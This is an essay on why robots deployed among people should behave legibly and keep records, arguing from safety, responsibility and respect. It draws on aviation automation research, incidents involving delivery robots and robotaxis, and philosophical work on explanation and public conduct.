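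Many current robots are hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs. In a typical driverless vehicle, a neural network may detect a pedestrian, a planner with explicit rules may decide to give way, and conventional software may apply the brakes. The log can then record that the car stopped because there was a pedestrian ahead, which is the kind of reason SHRDLU gave. But the readable part begins with the label "pedestrian", and if the network attached that label to a poster, the log will not show why. Gros and colleagues favour hybrids because people can inspect and revise explicit goals, though they concede that symbolic methods cope badly with large amounts of raw sensor data. Their argument that deep learning adapts poorly to new situations has weakened as learned controllers have improved, but their point about revising goals still holds.

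Some learned robot controllers also have an internal division, which is easier to read in some designs than in others. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, from 2025, first produces a short phrase for the next step, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements. Helix, which the humanoid manufacturer Figure announced the same year, has a slower network that interprets the scene and a faster one that moves the body, but the message between them is a list of numbers. An engineer can read the next step directly in π0.5 but would have to decode it in Helix. Even a readable phrase may not faithfully reflect what drives the movements, as with any description a learned model produces of itself.

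The phrase could also help people who never see a log. Sengers's transitions depend on a moment when the agent changes from one nameable activity to another, and a network that maps images straight to movements has no such moment. In a controller that generates an internal phrase for its next step, designers could use the change from "pick up the cup" to "return to the dock" as the cue for the robot to turn its camera towards the dock before it drives away.

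## The arguments from safety and from responsibility

Making a robot keep readable records and move in ways that show what it is about to do takes engineers time and can slow the robot down. There are two practical arguments that manufacturers and deployers owe people this effort anyway. The safety argument starts from injuries that happen because someone wrongly guessed what a machine would do, and the responsibility argument starts from the need for someone to answer for an injury afterwards.

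### The safety argument

1. People near a machine adjust their own movements to what they expect it to do.
2. Wrong expectations lead to injuries that correct ones would have prevented.
3. Those who put a machine among people must take reasonable steps to prevent injuries it contributes to.
4. Guards, low force and emergency stops do not prevent enough of these injuries by themselves.
5. Those who deploy a machine must therefore make it possible for people nearby to form correct expectations.

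Few people would dispute the duty to take reasonable steps, which also applies to ladders and lorries. The claims about expectations and substitutes are empirical. Much of the older evidence on expectations comes from aviation, where highly trained people have worked with automation for decades.

### Surprises in the cockpit

An automation surprise happens when an aircraft's automatic flight system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) collects the questions pilots ask when they describe such incidents: what the system is doing now, what it will do next, why it did what it did, and how to stop it. These are close to the four questions of the patient in the hospital ward.

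A surprise begins when the automation is set to do something other than what the crew expects. A pilot may have entered a command in the wrong mode, or the system may have changed mode by itself. Crews usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from their displays, for instance when it flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then they may have too little time to recover.

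An earlier simulator study found wide gaps in pilots' understanding of cockpit automation. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, had 20 airline pilots each fly an hour-long route in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen already had considerable airline experience on that aircraft. Just before take-off, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abort the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the engines to take-off thrust, so a pilot who pulls the throttles back must also disconnect it, or the throttles will move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out that step, and only three of them realised the omission when asked about it directly. Only five of the 20 could predict both of the main display messages that show, during the take-off run, whether the pilot can override the autothrottle.

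Later in the flight, the experimenters cut off the glideslope signal, a radio beam that guides the descent to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display, because the failure had only removed symbols from it and had not triggered a warning. Bystanders would have the same problem with a robot that stops signalling when its sensors fail.

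The sample was small, with only 20 volunteers, and the pilots described what they would do in an aborted take-off rather than performing one. They also handled most routine tasks well. Woods and Sarter accept that pilots' expertise usually compensates for clumsy automation and that most of these breakdowns have no serious consequences. The aviation research therefore supports a modest version of the claim about injuries, that wrong expectations are common even among professionals and occasionally contribute to an accident.

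According to Woods and Sarter, a system is most likely to surprise its users when it acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, they have gaps in their understanding of how it works in different situations, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. Pilots face this combination some of the time, but a bystander on a pavement faces it almost all the time, having given the robot no instructions, received no training and seen only its outside. Unlike pilots, bystanders can usually keep out of the machine's way, but they need to know which way it is going to do so.

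### A collision on a pavement

On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood when a delivery robot repeatedly swerved into his path. Chaney accelerated to get round the robot, but it braked to a full stop and the scooter ran into it. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports that, according to the manufacturer, Serve Robotics, the robot's system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and giving way to them had instead made it get in Chaney's way. The company said the robot then stopped, which it considers the fail-safe state, because it sensed a person close by.

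Chaney said that the robot's movement "seemed really intentional", as if it meant to block the way. Chaney was taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance, but attributed the wrong goal to the robot, which Serve had designed to yield. Chaney evidently also expected to have enough room to pass, and so sped up. The incident illustrates the claim that people adjust their movements to what they expect a machine to do.

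It is less clear that Chaney's expectation caused the collision, because the robot made the first error. If it had given way properly, it would have done no damage, however puzzling it looked. But once it was in the way, the outcome depended on whether Chaney could anticipate that it would stop, and it had kept moving from side to side with no sign that it was about to stand still.

Driverless cars have caused similar trouble by braking suddenly. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated cars operated by Zoox after reports of sudden braking and rear-end collisions. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that the cars had contributed to four collisions, each involving a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists. Three of the collisions caused injuries. Zoox acknowledged that its software may have wrongly predicted collisions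 and braked harder than necessary. According to the recall notice from NHTSA (2025), this could happen when a motorcyclist came up quickly from behind, and a rider has no reason to expect hard braking on a clear road.

Zoox fixed the fault in November 2024 with new software and did not have to explain anything to other road users. The cars now behave more like the ones that riders are used to following, so riders' existing expectations are more often correct. Under the safety argument, people must be able to form correct expectations, and designers can achieve this either by informing people or by building machines that do what people already expect. Four collisions are too few, though, to show what share of injuries from driverless cars involves wrong expectations.

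### Would guards, low force or stopping do instead?

A fence works very well because people who cannot reach a robot don't need to predict it. Factories used to fence off nearly all their robots for this reason. In a video that circulated in June 2026, a humanoid robot giving a martial-arts display in China accidentally kicked a child. Kowal (2026) reports in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* that the incident ended well. A rope a few metres from the robot would have protected the child more reliably than any cue about the next kick. But hospitals and delivery companies use robots because they can work where people are, so a fence would often defeat the purpose.

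Engineers can also make contact less harmful, with slower movements, lighter parts and joints that give way. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, including compliant mechanisms and collision avoidance. These measures protect people who can't form expectations at all, such as a toddler or a sedated patient, so comprehensible behaviour cannot replace them.

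Low force did not help in West Hollywood, however, because the robot had stopped and the momentum came from the scooter. A rider moving at 1.5 metres per second who takes one second to react will travel 1.5 metres before starting to brake. If a robot stops suddenly within that distance, the rider will hit it.

Stopping is the usual last resort, but in both the Serve and Zoox cases the stop was the hazard. Stopping is also harder for a two-legged robot, which may fall over if it simply cuts its power. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling may well be safer than staying upright, but someone walking briskly round that corner would find the robot in the way and still have to work out whether it was about to get up.

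An emergency stop that a person has to trigger depends even more on that person's understanding, because they must realise in time that the machine is about to do harm and know how to stop it. Seven of the 20 pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator could not name any way to disengage the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway signals. Bystanders often have no control to operate.

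One such bystander tried to rescue a cat in San Francisco on 27 October 2025. *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that the cat had gone under a driverless Waymo taxi that had stopped for passengers with its lights flashing. The woman crouched by the front of the car and tried to coax the cat out. Security footage that Mission Local (2025) obtained shows her backing away a couple of feet, and the car driving off within seconds and running over the cat, which died. She could have knocked on the window to alert a human driver. Flashing lights show that a car has stopped, but not when it will leave or whether it has detected someone crouching beside it.

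A person could have been in the cat's position. In May 2025 an e-scooter rider ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi and fell next to it. The robotaxi then started to move, but did not touch the rider. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes this to software that could lose track of a person lying beside a stationary or barely moving car. Zoox entered "N/A" in the recall form's field for any warning that might precede the defect.

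The claim that substitutes for comprehensible behaviour are not enough therefore holds for machines that move freely among people and are heavy, fast or able to become sudden obstacles. It does not hold for a robot behind a fence, and it is weak for a small, soft robot that moves slowly in an uncrowded room. Under the safety argument, designers and deployers have a duty that grows with the danger, and in some places they have hardly any.

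### The responsibility argument

Even perfect safety measures would leave some accidents, and the people they injure will want someone to answer for them. The responsibility argument runs as follows:

1. When a machine that people chose to deploy injures someone, some person or organisation should be answerable for the injury.
2. People are answerable for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it.
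3. If no one can predict what a machine will do, or find out why it acted, no one meets this condition.
4. Those who deploy machines must not expose others to injuries for which no one is answerable.
5. They must therefore deploy only machines whose behaviour someone can foresee and account for.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally blame a machine's operator for misusing it and its manufacturer for building it badly. Matthias argued that it is unfair to blame either of them for what a machine does if it goes on learning in use, because neither can predict its behaviour, even in principle. Society would then have to give up such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of the harm they do. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. The programmer and the commanding officer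 do not control what the weapon decides, and no one can punish the weapon, because it cannot suffer. Since a just war requires that someone be responsible for each killing, Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

Another proposal is to hold the machine responsible. In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino argue that people can trust a robot's ethical decisions only if these are predictable and explainable. They also argue that a robot that learns from its mistakes is better able to bear responsibility. But holding the robot responsible would do little for an injured patient. A robot cannot pay compensation, and blaming it would take pressure off the people who could change its design. Alaieri and Vellino report the worry that such a policy would encourage people to build dangerous robots.

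The weakest step in the responsibility argument is the inference that people are not to blame for behaviour they could not predict. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, but can foresee that it may bite one, and is responsible if it does. A manufacturer that sells a robot with unpredictable behaviour is in much the same position, because it knows that the behaviour is unpredictable. Matthias and Sparrow therefore seem to overstate how often no one is responsible.

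This objection still leaves a smaller gap. Suppose a hospital robot injures fewer patients than the porters it replaced, and the manufacturer tested it as thoroughly as anyone could expect. Then it breaks a patient's wrist. Taking the risk was reasonable, so there may be no one to blame, but the patient can still ask the hospital and the manufacturer what happened and what they will do about it. They cannot answer if no one can find out what happened. The responsibility argument is most persuasive in cases like this, where the problem is the lack of an explanation rather than the lack of someone to blame.

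### Who has to understand the machine beforehand?

Some philosophers have asked how to prevent the responsibility gap, not only how to allocate blame once it has opened. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires that what the system does be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands its capabilities and possible effects, and who recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible.

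Neither condition requires anyone to steer the machine from moment to moment. The robot arm that learned to stop for white sleeves instead of hands fails the tracking condition, even on days when it stops for everyone. The hospital wants it to stop because moving could hurt someone, but the arm responds to sleeves, which only happen to be present when that reason applies. Bystanders don't have to understand the arm for it to pass, but engineers do have to establish what it responds to, and a long run of correct behaviour is not enough to show that.

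Under the tracing condition, a company cannot claim human control merely by giving a member of staff a stop button. A nurse who supervises the robot but has never learned that it ignores bare arms could be blamed for an injury they had no way to prevent. The pilots in the simulator were qualified, yet most could not describe how to abort a take-off at low speed. Woods and Sarter note that analysts name human performance as a contributor to about 70 or 75% of aviation mishaps. They think many of these accidents are failures of coordination between people and machines, and they warn against treating the figure as proof that humans are the problem.

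They also recorded a typical response from designers, that the system "performed as designed". *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that the engineers behind the martial-arts robot similarly said it was working "as intended". Under the tracing condition this is no excuse, because if the robot did what its engineers intended, the kick can be traced to the people who chose the routine and decided where the audience would stand.

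### Who is owed the explanation?

Mark Coeckelbergh argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2020) that responsibility is a relation between those who act and those whom the action affects, and that being responsible includes being able to give the people affected reasons for what happened. He therefore rejects the idea that it is enough for a few engineers and officials to understand the machine and tell no one else, which is all the argument so far requires. In his view, humans have the duty to explain, and technical methods for explaining an AI system matter because they help humans fulfil it.

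On this account, Serve owed its explanation to Chaney before anyone else. It would not have met that obligation if only a regulator understood the accident, or if it gave Chaney an answer full of technical terms, because Chaney could not have used such an answer to judge whether the company had behaved acceptably.

Coeckelbergh's view makes the demand for an answer more convincing, but it leaves open how strongly a machine must affect someone before they are owed one. It clearly covers a patient with a broken wrist, and probably someone whom a robot forced off the pavement. It gives less support to a patient who merely wondered why a robot stopped at the bed, because the robot hardly affected them.

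### The ethical black box

A company has to find out what happened before it can answer anyone. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that every robot should therefore carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and the relevant internal states of the controller. A useful record would also include motor commands and the time of each entry. The box is passive and makes no ethical judgements. According to Kunze, Gunes and colleagues, in *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*, it is called ethical because its proponents think it irresponsible to deploy a robot without one.

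The record's main readers would be accident investigators, who cannot easily search hours of raw data. Kunze, Jirotka and colleagues therefore propose a system that answers questions about the record in ordinary language. It links each question to entries in a structured database of what the robot registered and did, and a language model then writes the answer. The system's operator can give different users access to different parts of the database to keep sensitive information private.

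In a hypothetical example from Kunze and colleagues, an investigator asks about a robot arm that has injured someone. The investigator learns that the robot was doing an assembly task alone, that somebody entered its workspace at 10:29, and that the arm registered abnormal forces at 10:34. These answers give the order of events but don't explain why the arm was still in use five minutes after the person came in. The log might show whether the robot had lost track of the person. If it had not, only the designers could explain why they thought it acceptable for the robot to carry on. Swartout found this kind of justification missing from program traces. Kunze and colleagues also concede that they cannot guarantee that the language model reasons properly from the record, so investigators would still need the underlying data.

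A recorder is useful only if it receives the relevant information. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a design in which one central component makes the robot's main decisions and receives a copy of all its information. If a rover in a nuclear waste store skips a waypoint, the operator can ask why, and the system can report the obstacle it detected and the rule against collisions. An inspector can also ask in advance why the rover could not drive to a spot too close to a waste drum. The system then tests the instruction internally and reports what prevents it. The design would therefore help people anticipate a robot's behaviour as well as investigate it, but it was a proposal that had not yet been implemented. It also limits neural networks to narrower jobs such as recognising objects, so it would not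 transfer easily to a robot whose movements come from a single learned model.

A good record could settle part of the dispute over the West Hollywood collision. In Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*, Chaney said that the robot stopped and then backed into the scooter. Serve says that it did not reverse, according to Particle.news' *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*. Timestamped records of the motor commands and wheel rotation would show whether the robot reversed. They would not establish what Chaney had expected, or whether it was sensible to design a robot to stop dead in front of a moving scooter.

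It also matters who can open the record. Waymo first stated that the cat in San Francisco had "darted" under its car as the car was pulling away. The footage from a nearby shop showed that the cat had been there for about 25 seconds. Waymo later said that it had not mentioned the woman because it did not want her to feel blamed, but it did not reply to Mission Local's request for the car's own video. The public learned the sequence of events from a shopkeeper's camera. When only the deployer can read a black box, the people affected depend on the deployer's account, and that account is the very thing they may want to check. (Whether the law should force companies to keep and share such records is a separate matter.)

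### Two objections

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm that its product or activity causes, even if no one was at fault. If Serve had to pay for every scooter its robots damaged, victims would be compensated without anyone having to understand the robot. This objection is right about compensation, and strict liability makes finding a culprit much less urgent. It might even lead to a better understanding of the robots, since a company that pays for every accident has a financial reason to find the causes.

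Even under strict liability, victims must normally still show that the machine caused the harm, which the parties may dispute when one says the robot reversed and the other denies it. Payment also doesn't prevent the next accident. Zoox could correct its software after the e-scooter accident only because it had worked out why the car moved. And a company can pay without explaining what happened, which in Coeckelbergh's view leaves part of its responsibility unmet. Strict liability is therefore a good supplement to understanding, and for minor damage it may be enough.

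Another objection is that someone must understand the accident, but not necessarily as it happens. If a robot carries a reliable recorder, investigators can reconstruct events later, and the robot need not be comprehensible to anyone at the time. This objection largely succeeds against the part of the responsibility argument that concerns the "why" question. The patient with the broken wrist needs an honest answer within weeks, and having it in the half second before the injury would not have helped.

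The objection that a log can replace comprehensible behaviour fails for the people who are supposed to be in control of the robot. The tracing condition requires someone to understand the robot's abilities before it injures anyone, and a log of the accident comes too late for that. The objection also fails against the safety argument, because a log can protect only the people who meet the robot after the accident.

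### Which people and which questions

The two arguments cover different audiences at different times:

| Question | Safety argument | Responsibility argument |
|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | Bystanders and operators, at the time | Investigators, from records |
| What will it do next? | Bystanders and operators, early enough to react | Designers and operators, in general terms before deployment |
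| Why did it act? | Anyone who needs the reason to predict the next movement | Investigators, and through them the people affected |
| What are its limits, and who controls it? | Bystanders and operators, mainly for the limits | Designers and operators for the limits, and the people affected for who is in control |

Safety is the strongest argument that bystanders should be able to predict what a machine will do, but it only indirectly supports their claim to know why. A cyclist needs to know that a car is about to brake, but can usually do without knowing what its software detected. The experiments on legible movement are relevant to how designers can make machines predictable to bystanders. It is harder to determine whether bystanders would still need to predict a machine's behaviour if it were reliable enough.

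The responsibility argument supports a claim to be given reasons for a robot's behaviour, but mostly for investigators and people already harmed. For everyone else, it supports only a claim to be able to find out which organisation runs the robot, which a name and telephone number on its side would satisfy.

Neither argument gives the hospital much reason to explain the robot's behaviour to the patient who watched it drive up, stop for some seconds and leave. The robot did not touch the patient, and the patient had no reason to move. If the hospital owes that patient an explanation, it must be for some reason other than preventing injuries or being accountable for them.

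## The argument from respect for people who share the space

The patient whose bed the robot visited may still feel that a machine drove up, stood over them and left as if nobody were there. Whether the patient was actually wronged depends on what people can demand from an institution that has power over them, and on what strangers can expect of each other in a shared space.

### A right to explanation

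In 2009 the school system of Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to evaluate teachers. It was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs because of it could not find anyone to explain why. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses cases like this to argue that people have a moral right to explanations.

Her argument rests on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. For this they need a say in the rules, enough knowledge of the rules to plan around them, and a way to get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected. A teacher who does not know what the model rewards has none of these.

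Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. The limit must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and not burden anyone so heavily that they could reasonably reject it. She concludes that a right to explanation meets these conditions in hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid, such as the criminal courts and the welfare system.

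These institutions must explain their general rules, the main reasons for them, and what people usually have to do to satisfy them. They do not normally have to reconstruct how a particular decision came about. Many people could not use even this limited explanation on their own, so the institution should also provide free experts, such as a caseworker who can tell a welfare applicant which signature is missing.

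### From the welfare office to the corridor

The argument fits a hospital well. Someone recovering from surgery cannot simply leave, the staff have authority over the ward, and people can claim medical care as a matter of justice. It fits a company that sends delivery robots along a pavement less well. Pedestrians can hardly avoid the pavement, but the company has no authority over them and decides nothing about their prospects.

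The next difficulty is that IMPACT was used to judge each teacher, while most of a robot's movements involve no judgement of anyone. The hospital robot made no decision about the patient if it was only using the gap between the beds to turn round, but it did if it cancelled a delivery of the patient's medicine. In that case the right carries over easily, and a nurse can be the free expert. The hospital should tell the patient that the medicine did not arrive, that two failed wristband scans cancel a delivery, and why it has that rule.

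Vredenburgh also holds that the right does not apply when the stakes are low. A robot that pauses in a corridor delays a passer-by by a few seconds, which is too little to support a right to know why it paused. The rules of deployment matter more, such as whether robots enter wards at night and whether they record what they see. For *Who Owns the Robot?* (2025), Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues held workshops with 22 people about robots that coach users in mental wellbeing. Participants asked how anyone could know that such a robot was safe, who owned it and its data, and why the job needed a robot at all. They came from university events and were thinking more about users than bystanders, but a hospital could answer these questions once for everybody.

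Explanation must also protect people better than the alternatives would, which it often fails to do in a corridor. A pedestrian has only a few seconds to choose a side, compared with the months a teacher has to act on an explanation. A robot that visibly keeps to the right helps the pedestrian more than any statement of its rules. As for the burden of explanation, a robot that explained every movement to every passer-by would be unbearable to listen to, but a hospital could cheaply publish the robot's rules and make sure that someone on each ward can answer questions about them.

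The right therefore covers decisions that an institution carries out through a robot and the rules under which it deploys robots, but not individual movements. Farooq and Iqbal (2025), in *Towards Transparent Ethical AI*, also think that people have a limited right to understand how robots make decisions that affect them. The limiting factors include the effect on people's lives, urgency and privacy, which are reasonable. They also include the complexity of the decision and the technical feasibility of explaining it, which are risky because a manufacturer could weaken the right by choosing a controller that nobody can explain. Vredenburgh avoids this problem by holding that when an institution imposes serious harms or withholds something people are entitled to, it may not use a procedure so opaque that they have no chance to learn how to comply.

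Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, even of a specific bureaucratic decision. If they are right, the patient's claim to be told about the cancelled medicine would have to rest on the hospital's ordinary duties of care, which are probably enough to support it. The patient's complaint about how the robot moved needs a different basis in any case.

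### How strangers make their conduct readable

The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Relations in Public* (1971), described how people on a crowded pavement avoid bumping into each other. He called anything that travels under a human pilot's control a vehicular unit. This includes ships, cars and even pedestrians, though a pedestrian's shell is only clothes and skin.

Pedestrians use their whole bodies to show where they are going, how fast, and how determined they are to stay on course. Goffman called this body gloss. Pedestrians also glance at people coming towards them from three or four paving squares away, and stop paying attention once a collision looks unlikely. If they are still unsure, they may try to catch the other person's eye to make sure they have been seen.

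Pedestrians who make their course clear early protect other people's dignity as well as their safety. Others can then avoid them with a slight change of angle while still at a distance, and so adapt, in Goffman's words, "without loss of self-respect". Having to jump aside at the last moment can be demeaning, even if nobody gets hurt.

Civil inattention is Goffman's earlier term for the way strangers look at each other as they pass. Hirschauer (2005), in *On Doing Being a Stranger*, describes it as a quick, open glance from a proper distance, after which both people lower their eyes. This shows that they have noticed each other and want nothing from each other. Hirschauer studied it in lifts, where passengers have to keep up their lack of interest for much longer than people passing on a pavement. They work hard at being unremarkable because people trust strangers they can safely ignore.

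Behaving comprehensibly does not require giving reasons. A visitor walking down a hospital corridor does not have to tell anyone where they are going or why, but they owe it to the people around them to behave in a way those people can recognise as harmless.

Goffman was describing what pedestrians do, mostly in American cities, and a common habit is not automatically a duty. The duty plausibly comes from fairness. Everyone on a pavement relies on other people to make their intentions clear and to give way a little, and does the same in return. If a company's robots depend on pedestrians to step aside but don't show what they will do next, the company benefits from this arrangement without contributing to it.

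### Cleaning robots at an airport

For *Walking with Robots* (2026), Brown, Pelikan and Broth recorded six hours of video of two cleaning robots at a large European airport. The robots mostly avoided collisions, but often forced people to change what they were doing. In one clip, a robot stops in the path of a couple and a mother with her child. They stop too, and for a few seconds nobody can tell whether the robot is giving way or stuck. When they start to walk round it, the robot sets off into the mother's new path, and she has to pull the child along almost at a run.

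In another clip, a robot heads for the gap between the first two people in a café queue. They move apart to let it through, but it stays where it is, wiggling slightly. One of them makes more room, but the robot turns away and goes round the far side of the queue, where the third person has to get out of its way. The robot failed to register a clear offer to let it through, so it and the people in the queue lacked what Suchman called mutual intelligibility.

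Brown and colleagues chose clips that would be useful to designers, so the study does not show how often such incidents happen. The delays were short, and some of the travellers looked amused. But the clips show that a robot can avoid touching anyone and still fall short of what people expect from any stranger with a trolley.

### What this asks of the hospital robot

While the robot is only passing through the ward, it should hold a steady course, slow down early, and choose which side to pass on while people are still several metres away. If it stops for someone, it should stay stopped until that person has gone by, so that people can rely on its stopping as a sign that they can go first. When it comes close to a person, it should show whether it has detected them, which serves the same purpose as eye contact between people.

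Stopping at the bed is harder to justify, because even a human porter who walked up to a patient, stood there for some seconds and left in silence would seem rude or slightly alarming. Most porters would say "Sorry, wrong bed", which explains little but lets the patient know that the visit is over and had nothing to do with them. The robot could say "No delivery here now, I'm leaving", provided that this is true. The phrase reveals nothing about anyone's medication, and a patient who wants to know more can ask the nurse.

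Civil inattention is harder to build. A person who looks away stops watching, but a robot can close its eyes and keep watching through a camera elsewhere on its body, as Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Knowledge Isn't Power*. If the hospital robot turns its head away from the patient in the next bed, its cameras should also stop recording that patient. Otherwise, it would be better for the robot not to turn away.

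### Nobody asked the bystanders

The patient never agreed to any of this, and even researchers who study robots in public rarely ask bystanders for consent. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), a study of robotic rubbish bins, had written permission from the business organisation that manages the site, and people who had actively dealt with the bins were asked for consent afterwards. Hidden operators were controlling the bins, but passers-by only incidentally involved were not asked, because the researchers judged those encounters trivial. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) took much the same approach. Brown and colleagues consider it infeasible to ask everyone who passes through a public space.

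These researchers were deciding whether people had to agree to take part in a study, which is different from agreeing to a robot's presence. But in both cases, the practical problem is that whoever manages the space gives permission on behalf of everyone in it.

A lack of consent does not make the encounter wrong, since nobody consents to meeting prams and cyclists either. In an article on social robots and the law and ethics of consent, Berzuk and colleagues note that people can owe each other legal duties of care without having agreed to anything. Pedestrians, for example, expect others not to harm them as they pass. Consent lets people accept risks that others would have no right to impose without it. A bystander who has not consented therefore keeps every ordinary claim to considerate treatment, and the hospital cannot argue that patients accepted the robot's odd behaviour by being on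 the ward.

A notice at the door would do little to change this. Berzuk and colleagues argue that informed consent is difficult to obtain even from the users of social robots, which imitate the behaviour of people or animals. Informed consent requires users to understand what the robot can do and to decide freely. Social design interferes with both, because people respond to a face or a gaze even when they know how it works. In one experiment the article cites, almost half the participants obeyed a robot that pressed them to continue a tedious task, although they knew they could stop at any time. Many of them believed the robot was broken or mistaken.

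That experiment put people under pressure, and a plain cart would have much less influence over a patient than a robot with a face and a voice. But if people who know how a robot works still cannot resist its influence, giving bystanders more information will not be enough to protect their autonomy. Berzuk and colleagues therefore want designers to match a robot's appearance more closely to its actual abilities and to preserve people's freedom to decide. On a ward where nobody chose to meet the robot, protecting that freedom is a good reason to leave off big, friendly eyes, in addition to the risk that emotional cues will deceive people.

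### People who cannot use the same cues

Goffman's pedestrians can see, know the local habits and are able to step aside, but many hospital patients cannot do all of these things.

A blind patient cannot see a robot's light or change of direction. Sounds are more useful, but people may not realise whom a sound is for. In *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of navigation robots for blind people, one participant thought a simple alert would be enough to make one or two pedestrians move, but that people in a busier place might not realise it was directed at them. The participant was speaking as the robot's user, about warning other people, but a blind patient on a ward full of beeping equipment would face the same ambiguity. For that patient, "delivery robot passing your bed" would be far more informative than another beep. Outside hospitals, according to *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*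 (2026), researchers who observed an earlier pilot of pavement robots found that the robots obstructed people and caused accessibility problems.

Children usually perceive the signals but may misunderstand what the robot is. Berzuk and colleagues report that children can regard robots as friends and tell them secrets they would not tell an adult, perhaps without knowing that the robot may be recording. A child who thinks the hospital robot is a playmate is likely to run towards it when it signals that it is about to turn.

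People with dementia may understand each of a robot's signals but forget the robot between visits. Participants in Thellman and Ziemke's experiments predicted a robot's behaviour much better after one demonstration. A patient who forgets the demonstration loses that benefit by the next visit.

Designers can help many of these people by giving each important signal in at least two forms, such as movement and speech. No signal will work for some patients, so the hospital has to use the robot in a way that doesn't require them to understand it. It can make the robot move more slowly or stay farther away, have a staff member walk beside it, or keep it off the ward. This is partly a matter of equality. Goffman observed that the rules of road traffic give people much the same rights whatever their sex, class, age, race or wealth. If only alert, sighted adults could understand a robot, everyone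 else would have a weaker right to use the corridor.

These patients also show a weakness in basing the whole claim on self-advocacy. Someone with severe dementia may not be able to use an explanation. If the claim depended on that ability, the hospital would owe the least to the people the robot is most likely to frighten. A relative or an advocate can ask questions and complain on the patient's behalf, which fits Vredenburgh's proposal for free experts. But the hospital also has a direct duty to the patient not to let a machine loom over the bed.

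### Is it only a matter of manners?

A sceptic could accept all this and still call it a matter of comfort or good manners. The airport considered its robots a success, and the delays they caused lasted seconds. If a cleaning robot makes 300 people a day pause for four seconds each, they lose 20 minutes in total, which may well be less than the working time the robot saves. Brown and colleagues reply that small frustrations accumulate and that cleaners had to spend much of their own time supervising the robots. But if lost time were the only complaint, the airport would have a fairly good answer.

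A more convincing reply is that the people did nearly all the adjusting. If a person blocks the way, others can say "excuse me" and expect a response. Travellers waiting outside the airport toilets had to snatch their bags out of a robot's path and could only stare when it stopped in front of the door. If people must always give way to a machine, they have a lower standing in that space than the organisation that sent it.

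One such encounter is a matter of manners and hardly worth a complaint. It becomes more serious when an organisation routinely imposes it on thousands of people, or imposes it on patients who cannot leave. Even then the claim is fairly weak, and other needs can easily outweigh it. For example, a robot carrying blood to an operating theatre may reasonably make everyone stand aside, however abruptly it moves.

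### What a machine can owe

Another objection is that only people can owe each other respect. A robot that cuts in front of someone does not insult them, any more than a falling branch would. This is true, but it does not excuse the people who deployed the robot. If a shop's automatic sprinkler soaks the pavement every morning, an owner who knows about it and leaves it running wrongs everyone who has to walk through the spray, even though the sprinkler itself wrongs nobody.

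Berzuk and colleagues leave open whether such duties belong to a robot's designers or to its programming, but only people and organisations can have them, just as only they can be responsible for injuries. Deployers can often meet these duties without new technology. The airport's cleaners, for example, preferred to run the robots at night, when the gates were quieter, and took over by hand when a robot got too close to people. Bystanders are owed this kind of care even where the law focuses on operators.

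### Valuable in itself, or for the sake of autonomy?

The argument from respect would still hold if robots never injured anyone, but it doesn't follow that understanding a robot is valuable in itself. Lift passengers who don't care how the lift chooses its next floor lose nothing by not knowing. If a patient tells the nurse they would rather not hear about the robot, the hospital can stop telling them without wronging them. This suggests that people have a claim to understand robots because understanding gives them control over their own situation.

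Most of the requirement derives from autonomy, because patients who understand the robot's behaviour can decide whether to wait, move, draw the curtain or object. But autonomy does not explain why the hospital should care how the robot approaches a patient who can do none of these things. For that patient, the requirement derives from their equal standing as a person, whom the hospital should not treat like furniture.

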